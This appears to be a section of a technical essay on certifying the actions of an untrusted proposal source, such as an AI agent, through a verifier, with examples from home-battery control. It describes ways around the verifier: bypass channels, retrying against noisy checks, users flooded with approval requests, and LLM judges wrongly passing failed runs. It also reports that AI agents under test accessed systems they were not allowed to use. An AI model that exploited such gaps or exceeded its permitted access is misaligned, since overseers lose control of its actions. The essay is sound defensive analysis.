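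The power-plant attacker in the previous section got drafts past the learned cost check even though they exceeded its nominal allowance. If the same network had been used to check safety, the attacker could have caused safety violations instead of a higher bill.

A learned score could serve as a safety check if somebody proved a limit on its error for every state and action, because the verifier could then add that limit as a margin. Without such a proof, the verifier can still use the score as an additional reason to refuse a proposal.

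Even an average error rate is hard to establish. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a language model that judged whether agents had completed their tasks. It wrongly passed four of the failed runs (10%), all from the same task. The true error rate could plausibly be as high as 20% if the runs are treated as independent, or about 37% if tasks are counted instead. Showing that the rate is no more than 5% would take about 59 separate failed tasks without one wrong pass. That limit would apply only to a single proposal, and the chance of a wrong pass can rise when the source retries.

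### Ways around the verifier

The theorem assumes that the source can affect the system only through the verifier. If a bypass is available with probability $p$, and the source uses it for an uncertified action whenever it can, the system executes an uncertified action with probability at least $p$, however good the verifier is.

A home battery may have several bypasses. The manufacturer's app might accept commands over the internet, or the source might run on the same computer as the verifier and be able to change the verifier's limits. The customer-service system described earlier had a bypass in its rules, because it executed the third rejected attempt anyway. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that AI agents under test had accessed external systems they were not supposed to.

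Engineers have to examine the computers, networks and permissions around the source to rule out a bypass. For the battery, they could give only the verifier the password for the control interface and run the source on a separate machine. Their findings are evidence about the trusted core and stay valid when the source changes, unless the new source needs more access or can defeat protections that held against the old one.

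When the verifier is a person, a source that requests approval too often can end up without a verifier. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* cites the developers of OpenClaw, an agent program, who observe that users switch to unattended mode once approval requests arrive faster than they can read them.

The guarantee can also fail when there are several verifiers. Suppose a house's breaker allows 10 kW and the appliances are using 4 kW. One verifier approves charging the battery at 4 kW and another approves charging the car at 4 kW. Either would be safe alone, but together they bring the total to 12 kW. Wan and colleagues prove their theorem for a single verifier and write that the risk calculation would have to be redone for several.

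### When the source and verifier share a forecast

In the battery example, 6 kWh is stored at the start of hour 2. Suppose the source and the verifier both use a forecast of 5 kW for hours 3 and 4. The grid can supply 4 kW, so the battery would have to provide 1 kWh in each hour and keep its minimum of 1 kWh. By this calculation, 3 kWh at the start of hour 3 is enough. The source proposes discharging 3 kWh while electricity is expensive, and the verifier admits this action.

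The house then uses 6 kW, for which the battery would have needed 5 kWh. The battery supplies 2 kWh in hour 3 and reaches its minimum. In hour 4, no action can meet the load without breaking a constraint. The meter shows in hour 3 that the forecast was wrong, but by then the battery can't recharge because the house needs everything the grid can supply.

A planner with a better forecast would have saved 5 kWh for hour 3 and never exposed the verifier's mistake. Engineers who tested the system with that planner might have concluded that the verifier was sound. The system would have started breaking constraints when they replaced the planner with one that used the verifier's forecast.

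A real controller can't remove the uncertainty about a household's later consumption by checking more carefully. *Emissions and electricity costs of residential PV-battery systems* (2026) distinguishes controllers that decide before measuring the current period from those that decide afterwards, but later consumption is unknown in both cases. Controllers with perfect knowledge of the future serve only as a benchmark.

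The verifier in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues had the actual values for later consumption, so the absence of violations there gives no evidence about what would happen if the forecast were wrong.

If the verifier used a different forecast from the source's, the two would be less likely to make the same mistake, but the verifier's forecast could still be too low. The verifier therefore needs an upper limit on the load rather than a forecast, preferably one that the wiring or a controllable switch enforces. If the limit is only statistical and the load exceeds it on one evening in 1,000, there is about a 31% chance that this happens at least once in a year, and the bound on violations should include that risk.

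### What the verifier can't measure

Sometimes a verifier can't be both safe and useful because its measurements don't tell it enough. Suppose the battery holds either 5 or 6 kWh at the start of hour 2. Discharging 1 kWh is safe if it holds 6, but not if it holds 5. Wan and colleagues prove that any verifier facing two such states satisfies

$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

Here $\alpha$ is the risk that the verifier admits a non-viable action when the battery holds 5 kWh. The lost usefulness, $\beta$, is the probability that it doesn't admit the discharge when the battery holds 6 kWh. The distinguishability, $\delta$, is the largest difference between the two states in the probability of any measurement result. It is 0 if the measurements look the same in both states and 1 if they always reveal the true state.

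The proof compares how often the verifier admits the discharge in each state. With 5 kWh in the battery, the verifier may admit it with probability at most $\alpha$. The verifier's decision depends only on the measurements, so changing the state to 6 kWh can raise this probability by at most $\delta$. At 6 kWh, the verifier therefore admits the discharge with probability at most $\alpha + \delta$, even though the discharge is safe in that state.

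If the risk must be no more than 0.01 and the distinguishability is 0.1, the verifier admits this useful action at most 11% of the time. That distinguishability is very low, since someone guessing which of two equally likely states holds would be right at most 55% of the time. One reading from a meter with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 4 kWh would give a distinguishability of about 0.1. With that reading, even the best possible test would admit the action only about 2% of the time, so the actual loss can be greater than the inequality requires.

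More readings help if their errors are independent. To admit the action 90% of the time with a 1% risk, the best test would need about 210 readings from this meter. But if the meter always reads 1 kWh too high and nobody knows it, even a million readings won't reveal the error.

In other cases, the measurements leave out a quantity that matters. Suppose two batteries can each hold between 1 and 10 kWh, and an action is safe only if the first holds at least 5. The meter shows only their total, which is 10. The first battery might hold 5 kWh or only 2, and you couldn't tell which from further readings. *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (2026), a companion to the paper by Wan and colleagues, proves that if a linear constraint depends even partly on something the measurements don't reflect, no amount of measuring is enough to admit the action with certainty.

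Engineers can still keep such a system safe. They may be able to rule out the dangerous state in advance. For instance, a total of 15 kWh means that the first battery must hold at least 5. The verifier can also allow only actions that are safe in every possible state, or use the fallback if there are none. If the single battery might hold 5 or 6 kWh, discharging nothing in hour 2 is safe in both cases, but the household must buy more electricity at the high price.

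### How to make the guarantee independent again

Wan and colleagues recommend a verifier that works in this order:

1. It uses its measurements to calculate a range that contains the true state with a known probability.
2. It works out which actions are viable in every state within that range.
3. It compares the source's proposals with this set, which it doesn't change during the step.

Suppose the battery's charge is 6 kWh, give or take 0.5. The verifier assumes the worst case of 5.5 and allows a discharge of up to 0.5 kWh. If the source proposes a 1 kWh discharge a thousand times, the verifier refuses every time. But it must not take a new reading after each refusal, because the source could then keep trying until a reading happened to be wrong.

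The calculation in the second step should be deterministic and guarantee that every admitted action is viable throughout the range. Then all the $\varepsilon_t$ are zero, and the bound in the earlier 1,000-step example falls from 11.1% to 1.1%. Determinism alone isn't enough, because a language model that always chooses the most likely next token is deterministic but can consistently make the same mistake.

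The remaining statistical risk is in the range of possible states, which must cover all the measurements together. If each of 13 independent sensors has a range that contains the true value 95% of the time, all 13 ranges do so only 51% of the time. Widening each range from about 1.96 to 2.89 standard deviations restores the joint probability to 95%. For the water tanks, calculating the set before the source proposes an action would help only if the verifier also allowed for errors in all ten sensors.

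The ranges must also hold for the whole run. With a new 95% range every hour and independent errors, the chance of at least one wrong range in a day is 71%. Widening the ranges to about 3.1 standard deviations would reduce this to no more than 5%, but the verifier would then have to refuse more actions that are useful to the household.

When engineers can't avoid testing proposals statistically, they could limit the number of attempts and divide the permitted risk among them. With at most 50 attempts and a total risk of 5%, each test may have an error rate of 0.1%. This works however the errors depend on each other.

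Some tests also keep their error rate no matter how often someone checks the results. In the robot simulation, two such tests wrongly adopted a new policy less than 1% of the time, but they detected a real improvement of eight percentage points in only 61% and 86% of cases. *PACE* (2026) applies this kind of test to agents that change their own instructions. The test accepted the one genuine improvement at every setting and accepted no false ones. When a rule simply kept changes with higher scores, 33 to 53% of the changes it accepted were false improvements. If a source can submit many candidates, engineers still have to divide the permitted risk among them.

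### A test with an inaccurate verifier

Zhou and colleagues also ran their battery experiment with random errors in the verifier's prediction of the next state. The simulated battery itself still followed the correct equations. There were 100 runs:

| Largest error, as a share of the state's range | Fallback computations saved | Regret | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.5% | 0.8% | 0 |
| 5% | 55.7% | 1.6% | 0 |
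| 10% | 51.5% | 2.0% | 0 |
| 20% | 44.5% | 1.9% | 0 |

They conclude that errors in the verifier make the system slower but not less safe. This is surprising, because an error should sometimes make a bad action look acceptable. Suppose the range is 10 kWh, so the largest errors are 2 kWh in either direction. A proposal that would leave the battery 0.5 kWh below its minimum would then pass 37.5% of the time. If the verifier drew a new error for each attempt, a source that made the proposal ten times would have about a 99% chance of getting it through.

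Unless some margin in the check absorbed the errors, the source probably made few or no proposals that were only slightly over a limit. In that case, the result would reflect the source as much as the verifier. A harder test would combine the errors with the attacker that tries to cause violations, but Zhou and colleagues ran that attacker only against the exact verifier.

When the verifier makes random errors, the safety proof no longer applies, so the number of test runs matters. If 100 independent runs produce no violations, up to 3% of runs could still have one, at 95% confidence. Each run lasts a day, so this could mean about 11 days with a violation every year. The 3% limit applies only to the source and conditions tested.
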